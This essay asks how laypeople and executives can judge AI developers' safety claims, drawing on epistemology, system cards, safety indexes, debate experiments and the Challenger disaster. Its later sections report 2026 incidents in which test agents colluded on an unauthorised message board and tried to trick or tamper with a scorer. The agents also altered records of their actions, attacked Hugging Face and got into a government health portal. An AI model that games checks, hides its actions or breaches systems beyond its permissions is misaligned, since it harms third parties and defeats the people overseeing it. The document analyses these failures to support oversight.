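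A layperson can judge a treatment without understanding it if the outcomes are common and easy to see. This was true of early inoculation, which used smallpox itself. In Boston's epidemic of 1721, about 2% of inoculated people died, compared with about 14% of those who caught the disease naturally, so anyone who could count deaths could see that inoculation helped. Europeans had been inoculating people for about 50 years when Louis XVI was inoculated in 1774, within weeks of his grandfather's death from smallpox.

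Several readers replied to Wentworth along these lines, suggesting that buyers could pay for results, run trials or ask experts to bet on their claims. One reader would trust a man who defeats commercial locks on YouTube to advise on locks. Wentworth answered that a buyer who relies on such demonstrations may hire someone skilled at the wrong thing, because the lock may not be the building's weak point. Similarly, a jailbreaking contest would show who is good at jailbreaking, but not whether jailbreaks are the main danger.

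Checking a claim can be much easier than establishing it. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a woman says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If she can't see a difference, she has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right ten times in a row. He can therefore confirm that she sees a difference, although he still can't see it himself.

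Something similar is possible with AI evaluators. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. A minister who knows nothing about neural networks can understand that result. But Anthropic had planted the fault, and a team that finds planted faults may still miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

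Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful than Hardwig. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between rival experts:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of them, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

Suppose a developer says its new model cannot give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, and a critic disagrees. The parent who uses GOV.UK Chat wants to know whom to believe.

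A layperson probably can't assess a developer's safety argument directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when its truth is inaccessible to the novice, and much of the argument will be esoteric, including, for example, the claim that a test on repairing failed laboratory procedures covers the difficult steps in making a weapon. She can still watch how the developer and a critic respond to each other. If the critic answers every point the developer makes and the developer leaves the critic's points unanswered, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the critic knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs, because people can acquire both through practice or coaching.

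This works best when both sides meet on equal terms. The developer alone writes a system card and can choose which objections to answer. It may also refuse to publish details of its biological tests because they could help someone build a weapon. That is often a good reason, but it leaves the parent unable to tell whether the developer has an answer at all.

### Credentials and values

Laypeople can check experts' credentials more easily than their safety claims. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva argues that laypeople's best option is to look for institutional signs of expertise, such as advanced training, professional employment and recognition from other experts. These signs identify virologists fairly well but work less well for AI safety, which is too young to have a standard qualification. A prize for inventing a way to train models is also weak evidence that the winner can predict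 how people will misuse them.

Fileva also warns that expert advice often includes judgments from outside the expert's field. In spring 2020, epidemiologists could estimate how far a lockdown would slow the spread of COVID-19. But whether to have one also depended on its effects on the economy and on people living alone, and on how to weigh those effects against lives saved. Even a unanimous recommendation from epidemiologists would have rested partly on judgments outside their expertise.

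The word "serious" in the developer's claim raises the same problem. A virologist may be able to estimate that a model increases a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, but her training doesn't equip her to judge whether that is serious help, or whether the model's benefits justify the increase.

### Interests

Goldman considers an expert's interests among the easiest things for a novice to learn about. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

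A favourable report might be only weak evidence that a drug is good. Suppose that half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Even if every unfavourable report was correct, the company-funded researchers would have caught only 5 of every 50 poor drugs and passed the other 45, or 90%. They would also have passed every good drug, so a pass from them would multiply the odds that a drug was good by only about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9). The non-profit researchers would have passed 24% of poor drugs, so a pass from them could multiply the odds by about 4.

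The real difference may be smaller, because companies may have funded studies only of drugs that already looked promising. If drug companies rarely publish bad news about their own products, the calculation also explains why a company's admission of danger is stronger evidence than its reassurance.

By this reasoning, the parent should discount the developer's claim. But the critic may run a charity that raises money by warning about AI, or may have built a reputation as a pessimist. When both sides have something to gain, the parent needs to know how strongly each side's interest affects its judgment, and she usually has no figures like those for cancer drugs. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field, such as a tendency to exaggerate the strength of findings to attract funding for everyone in it, is even harder for a novice to detect.

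### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. To use them, a novice has to know which of the expert's past answers were right. She can sometimes find out, because some claims that only experts can assess beforehand become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses must know something that other people don't.

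Laypeople can judge some of developers' claims by what happens later. If a company says that a safeguard will withstand a certain attack and outsiders defeat it the same week, everyone can see that the company was wrong. A layperson could reasonably trust a company less on biological weapons if it had often been wrong about jailbreaks, though the two subjects require different skills.

The claim about weapons is much harder to score. If no attack occurs, the model could have been harmless, its safeguards could have worked, or nobody could have tried. If an attack does occur, investigators may not be able to tell whether the model made a difference, and any answer would come too late to prevent the harm. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out the track records of the experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic,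 and casts doubt on whether novices who try to settle such disputes will reliably reach better-justified judgments.

### When agreement adds evidence

A developer might answer the critic by citing several experts who endorse its claim. How much evidence their endorsements add depends on how the experts came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by asking the followers, even if there are thousands of them.

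Suppose the parent starts with even odds that the model is low-risk, and that an expert would endorse 60% of low-risk models and 20% of the others. An endorsement is then three times as likely if the model is low-risk, a likelihood ratio of 3. It therefore raises the parent's odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second expert with the same accuracy might judge independently, repeat the first expert's view, or do something in between.

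| What the parent hears | Calculation | Odds that the model is low-risk | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | 1 × 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two independent endorsements | 1 × 3 × 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| An endorsement, and a second from someone who always repeats the first | 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| An endorsement, and a second from someone who copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently | 1 × 3 × 4/3 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
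| An endorsement and an independent refusal to endorse | 1 × 3 × 1/2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

In the fourth row, the second expert endorses the model after the first does with a probability of 80% if it is low-risk (50% by copying and 30% by judging) and 60% if it isn't (50% and 10%). Dividing 80 by 60 gives 4/3. In Goldman's terms, a second expert Y adds support to a claim H that expert X already believes only if:

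P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

For a second expert's agreement to count as further evidence, that expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert could meet this condition by running a separate test or by checking the first expert's reasoning carefully for mistakes. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices should assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from the same third party, even when they don't influence each other directly.

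AI experts may share an employer, a funder or a dataset. Ten employees of a developer who all hold its shares could be wrong in the same direction for the same reason. Outside researchers may be less independent of each other than they look, because one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has paid for much of the work on AI safety outside companies. If the funder chooses people who share its outlook, some of their agreement will come from that choice, though this doesn't make them wrong.

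Agreement among experts, even honest ones, is limited as evidence when they all rely on the same data. Suppose everyone's opinion rests on one test, which gives a reassuring result for 90% of low-risk models and 30% of other models. A reassuring result has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it triples the odds that a model is low-risk, however many experts read it. Someone would have to run a different test to raise the odds further.

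### Disagreement about catastrophic risk

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has called such fears preposterous, so a layperson who relies on credentials can't choose between them.

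Laypeople can't settle the matter by counting more researchers either. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of human-level AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. These answers are not independent measurements, because respondents had read many of the same papers and news stories, and nobody has observed the event they were estimating.

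Many AI researchers also know little about catastrophic AI risk. *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources to achieve them, and it is one of the main arguments for worrying about catastrophe. Experts who know the argument may understand the risk better, but people who already find the risk plausible are also more likely to study the argument.

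Discussion did little to bring the two sides together in the most careful attempt so far. The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics discuss it for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a slow way to learn who is right. If the 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the concerned group would give any one year a 99.7% chance of passing without a catastrophe, and the sceptics would give it almost 100%. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1.003 times as likely on the sceptics' view as on the concerned group's. Forecasts of earlier events, such as what models will be able to do next year, offer a faster test.

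Averaging the two estimates is also harder than it sounds, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which is the same factor away from each estimate, is about 1.5%. Fileva thinks that when experts disagree, laypeople should treat each side as having at best an opinion, not knowledge. On this view, the parent shouldn't accept anyone's claim that science has shown the risk to be negligible or catastrophe to be likely, but she still doesn't know which precautions are worthwhile.

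### What system cards leave unexplained

A system card could help provide several of Goldman's kinds of evidence by publishing the developer's arguments and letting other experts look for flaws. To do that, it has to explain how the test results support the conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain this.

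Stein-Perlman gives examples in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implied that they couldn't do so yet. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Its model o3 did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. On the others, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested dangerous ability, if anything. OpenAI didn't explain how it had reached its conclusion or what results would have changed its mind.

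He also disputed Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. He thought Anthropic had not done enough on at least one test to draw out the model's full ability, such as giving it good tools and enough attempts. A low score shows that a model can't do a task only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high score.

OpenAI may have had good unpublished reasons for its judgment about o3. Both models date from early 2025, so the details are weak evidence about either company's latest reports. But a reader can use Stein-Perlman's method without knowing any biology. The parent can't tell whether a virology test is well designed, but she can see whether the developer said in advance what score would count as dangerous, what score the model got and, if it scored above that line, why it is still safe. If any of these is missing, she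 has a reason to withhold trust, but not to think the model is dangerous.

Reports also differ in what they disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on details such as sample questions and exact test conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the model. A layperson needs the first two to apply Goldman's tests of credentials and interests.

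Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated how well the evidence supported 412 such claims, taken from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project. It rated 38.1% of all claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Most Hugging Face cards are much shorter than a frontier developer's system card, so these percentages don't carry over to Anthropic or OpenAI.

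### Public ratings

Few people will read a 200-page system card, but more might look at a rating. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores developers out of 100 for the information they disclose about their models, from training data to effects after release. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score for 13 companies was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed many of the questions and added new companies, so the fall doesn't mean every developer became more secretive.

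The index measures disclosure, not safety. A developer could score well by publishing a full account of a dangerous model, and IBM's high score is of little use for judging frontier risks because IBM doesn't train the most capable models. The parent can mainly infer from a high score that other experts have material to examine.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to answering her question. The institute is a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on public information and the companies' own survey answers. The index uses the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The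 table summarises the grades by subject.

| Subject | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 of 9 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2 of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2 of 9 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 of 9 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 of 9 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 of 9 |

Some results are closer than the letter grades make them look. Anthropic missed a B−, which starts at 2.7, by 0.04 points, and OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. If the reviewers had scored OpenAI very slightly higher, both would have received the same overall grade. The gap between these two companies and the three with an overall F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) is much more likely to reflect a real difference.

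Some companies may have received low grades partly because they didn't answer the survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond. Mistral, which came last, said that the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit, because a company can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied, so it can't promise the same safeguards as a company that keeps control of its model. But the lack of those safeguards could equally be a reason for a low grade.

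The institute also campaigns about AI risk, and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Readers therefore have reason to look closely at who the reviewers are, especially on existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. The institute's factual claims are easier to check. For example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new documents, though few people would do so without being told where to look.

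Both indexes rely heavily on what the developers publish, so neither is fully independent of them. If a developer misreports a test in its system card, reviewers who give it credit for running the test will repeat the error, and so will journalists who report the grade. The parent may then think she has three sources for a claim that comes only from the developer.

### Arguing before a judge who lacks the facts

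If novices learn something from watching experts argue, they might learn more from a debate designed to help them. AI researchers have tested this because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In a typical experiment, two debaters read a long story that the judge can't see. They argue for different answers to a question about it, and the judge decides who is right.

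In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short written arguments for the right answer and a wrong one. The second study added a round of rebuttals. In neither study did the arguments make people more accurate on hard questions. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled human debaters and longer exchanges. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

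Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the other debater.

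That result depended partly on a tool that marked quotations as verified if they appeared in the story. The judges couldn't read the story, but they knew neither debater could invent a passage. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested weaker AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for a randomly chosen answer, but not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

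*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate in conditions closer to a public dispute. AI systems argued over whether claims about COVID-19 or climate change were true, and the judges were people who already had views on those topics. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser. People with mainstream views gained the most, up to 15 points on COVID-19, while sceptics gained about 5. Even a well-run debate helps less when the judge has already taken a side, as many people have with AI companies.

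In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) found that dishonest debaters could defend a false answer with an argument so long and complicated that their opponents knew it was wrong but couldn't show the judge the flaw. A safety case for a frontier model can easily be that long even if no one intends to deceive.

In nearly all these experiments, one of the two answers was known to be right and both debaters had the same information. A developer and an outside critic would rarely have the same information, because the developer has the raw test results and the critic may have only the system card. The parent also has no neutral tool for checking whether the developer is quoting its own data fairly.

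## Whether decision-makers understand the systems well enough to secure them

Executives and ministers are often laypeople too when they decide whether an AI system should run. They see more documents than the parent does and can pay for advice, but their mistakes affect everyone who depends on the system. Even if nobody lied or acted recklessly, an unsafe system could go ahead for the following reasons:

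1. To secure a system, someone has to foresee how it could fail.
2. People with authority over advanced AI systems often can't foresee this themselves.
3. They often can't tell which advisers can.
4. They may therefore sincerely approve an unsafe system.

This argument holds even if everyone's motives are good. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a chief executive could have benevolence and integrity but too little ability. A journalist who investigated only her honesty would miss this danger.

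Step 3 matters a good deal. Suppose a competent adviser would object to 90% of unsafe systems and an incompetent one to 20%, and that the chief executive approves anything her adviser doesn't object to. If a quarter of advisers are competent and she picks one at random, she will approve 62.5% of unsafe systems. If she can pick a competent adviser nine times out of ten, she will approve only 17%, even though she understands the systems no better.

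### Two dialogues about security

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, set out much of this argument in two fictional dialogues. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral, a computer security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why it is harder to make software secure than to make it work. Coral imagines a program that accepts one-kilobyte inputs. Of about 10^2,400 possible inputs, perhaps 10^100 make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might.

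Coral adds that any process that searches hard for a particular result, malicious or not, can push a system into states its designer never imagined. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running software to complete a task, can be such a process. Checking that it behaves well on ordinary tasks is then rather like trying random inputs.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the skill of ordinary paranoia from that of security mindset, a term he takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer who fears that someone will steal a password file might encrypt the file and hide the key. Security mindset means asking which assumptions a system's safety depends on and trying to remove them. A programmer with this skill would store only a scrambled version of each password that even the computer can't unscramble, so there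 is no key to keep secret. Both programmers are making an effort, and a manager who doesn't understand the difference might prefer the one who adds more defenses.

In MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. She worries that someone could fool the drones into giving away money. Mr. Topaz, who heads the project, answers that of course the company won't program them to do that. Coral concludes that he imagines how the drones should work but not how they might fail. Amber protests that he has made real advances in drone technology, but Coral thinks security is a separate talent that even brilliant engineers can lack.

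Topaz, a character in Yudkowsky's dialogue on security mindset, lacks that mindset and would also struggle to hire someone who has it. Yudkowsky draws on the investor Paul Graham, who argued that most chief executives lack the taste to recognise a great designer. A rival of Apple that looks for another Steve Jobs will probably get someone good at impressing executives. Wentworth extends this argument to every kind of expertise. His example is Louis XV, who died of smallpox in the same year that a dairy farmer protected his family from it with cowpox. The king could have paid for that knowledge, but he had no way to tell it apart from false cures.

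Even a real expert might achieve little at Topaz's company. Topaz wants to reach the market before his competitors, so an adviser imposed by his investors would have to win an argument over every precaution. Coral thinks the security specialist needs the standing of a co-founder, partly because an adviser without that authority can know exactly what is wrong and still be overruled.

She thinks about the project's chances in odds. If the odds against a secure product are a million to one, advice that improves them fivefold still leaves them at 200,000 to one. The same advice would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%, because odds of 15 to 85 become 75 to 85. The same advice therefore helps most when a project's leaders are already fairly good.

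The dialogues are fiction, and Yudkowsky made Topaz hopeless to illustrate his point. In a LessWrong discussion of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a commenter who had worked for a consultancy described poor fraud prevention at large, successful companies. Those companies lose some money to fraud every year, but stricter precautions might cost more than they save. The commenter argued that if every organisation without expert-level security were doomed, the world's financial system ought to be about to collapse.

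PayPal also fits Yudkowsky's argument poorly. Its founders didn't foresee how much fraud they would face, but they noticed their losses and built tools to reduce them. Step 1 is therefore too strong. An organisation needs foresight mainly for failures that it wouldn't notice or survive, because it can learn from the rest.

### What nobody knows

Decision-makers can be ignorant in different ways, which need different remedies. When nobody knows how a system might fail, only research can help. When engineers know and their leaders don't, the organisation needs a better way to pass on bad news. If leaders know about a danger but don't act, telling them more will change little.

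Developers admit that they don't fully understand their models. In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn this and "are right to be concerned". Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, but a model's inner workings are billions of numbers produced by training. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it chose one word over another. Amodei wrote that developers therefore can't meaningfully predict certain harmful behaviours, such as deceiving people or seeking power, and struggle to rule them out.

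Interpretability is the study of AI models' inner workings. Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, they had found at most about 3%. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive before then, in 2026 or 2027.

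Something can be safe even if no one knows how it works. Doctors gave patients aspirin and observed its effects for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Similarly, a developer can learn a lot about a model by testing it. But testing is less reliable for detecting deception. Amodei said it is a bit like finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him, since a deceptive model might behave well whenever it appeared to be under test.

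AI agents still surprised specialists in 2026, though researchers may have learned a good deal since April 2025. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site. One of the outside researchers who investigated titled her essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone would solve the problem. Even with the best adviser, a chief executive would still have faced some of this risk.

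### How organisations lose information

An organisation's engineers may understand a danger that its leaders never properly hear about. The best-known study of how this happens is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA in a conference call that cold weather might stop the seals from working. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled the engineers and recommended launching. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval didn't hear about the disagreement.

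In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had mostly followed safety rules. She had first suspected that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Since 1981, some shuttle flights had returned with O-ring damage that the design didn't allow for. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the next flight, so they came to accept more and more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

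She also described "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's structure hides information without anyone intending it. Specialists saw only their part of the shuttle. Each level of management received a shorter summary than the level below, and the summaries recorded that engineers had judged the O-rings an acceptable risk, but not how uneasy some of them had become. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management's figure was as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

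Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch complicates the argument that leaders make bad decisions because they don't understand the technology. Many of the managers involved were engineers who could follow the technical discussion, and they heard the Thiokol engineers' warning about the cold. The evidence for that warning was weaker than it looks now, because gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F (24°C), and NASA expected stronger evidence linking cold to seal damage. More expertise at the top might not have prevented the launch, but requiring Thiokol to prove that the launch was safe, rather than that it was unsafe, probably would have.

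### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's account of the July attack, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lets outsiders trace who knew what, though it has some gaps that press reports fill.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises another alert | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
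| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity causes an outage | The leaders in charge don't know about the agents' message board |
| By 8 July | OpenAI has made repairs and resumed testing | The same leaders still don't know how much the agents have been co-operating |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
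| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the decision on 27 June. OpenAI later learned of the attack in much the same way as everyone else. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI recognised its own part three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

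The events of early July closely resemble step 4 of the argument. OpenAI's leaders responded to a problem, believed they had dealt with it and allowed testing to resume, and within days the agents were attacking another company. But some of the relevant knowledge already existed inside OpenAI and hadn't reached the leaders, who don't seem to have picked the wrong adviser. This is closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy than to Yudkowsky's Mr. Topaz.

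The staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have become used to odd behaviour, as NASA's engineers had. Models have cheated on tests for years, mostly in harmless ways, and OpenAI describes most such cheats as simple shortcuts. But this explanation is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published what the staff were thinking. It is also unclear how many similar alerts had turned out to be unimportant. If there had been hundreds, stopping for each would have been impractical, and this one would have stood out much less at the time than it does now.

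*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's summary says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the full report published with it words this differently. The Next Web quotes the full report as saying that they "could have". OpenAI concedes only in the summary that its staff or their procedures fell short.

### What the outside investigators found

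METR, the organisation that timed software developers using AI, also investigated the attack, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written while reasoning, almost all from 7 to 13 July.

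About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test of hacking skill. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. The agents also tried to alter records of what they had done, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

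Much of this effort was pointless. Many agents already had the answers they needed but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had solved. Specialists had long known that models cheat, and could perhaps have predicted that impossible tasks would encourage it. But it would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would attack another company because they had misunderstood a scorer.

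The investigation can't establish what OpenAI's leaders knew. By agreement with OpenAI, it covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the safeguards or the company's response. Greenblatt notes that the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. The dates on which staff noticed the earlier warnings therefore come from OpenAI alone. OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings that make it look careless, but it could have left others out.

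### The Medicare portal

A second OpenAI incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved some files that weren't public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI gave no notice until 10 September, 84 days after the access. In Australian time, the access took place on 19 June, which makes the gap 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents released to the Australian parliament that show how that time was spent.

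| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody for most of the time |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI, whose email to the government lay unread |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia's technical staff, who were checking the report |
| Nine days after the email | | The Prime Minister's office |

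OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and test runs, and may have known about it slightly earlier. Before then, nobody was looking in the right place. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, hadn't noticed the breach either, and Albanese said the official investigation would examine why.

OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It eventually wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

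Sam Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September. According to Bot Mutiny, which relays The Guardian's reporting, Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach. An outsider can't tell whether Altman's staff hadn't told him, which would show that staff were slow to pass on bad news inside OpenAI, or whether he knew and kept quiet, which would raise a question about his candour.

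In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April.

### Knowing without acting

Some of what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI hadn't applied known precautions. It already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on much of its internal work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had also deliberately run the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do.

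People made these choices, as the security specialist Cris Thomas argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* when he said the agents didn't "lower the guardrails, or decide it was safe to keep running". But outsiders don't know how far up the company those choices were considered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some warnings that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on, so the company didn't knowingly ignore all of them.

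An alert is also useful only if someone responds in time. On 27 June a monitoring tool worked as intended, but the test continued. In the first MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky suggests having an advanced AI stop and wait for permission before it uses a new ability, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator noticing a danger and pressing a button fast enough.

Leaders may also knowingly accept a danger because they think stopping would be worse. Amodei wrote that it would be "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how extremely powerful AI systems work. His company has kept building more capable models, arguing in part that less careful competitors would do so anyway. He may be right about that. Either way, he already knows about the problem, so a course on AI safety would not change his decision.

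### Organisations that buy AI

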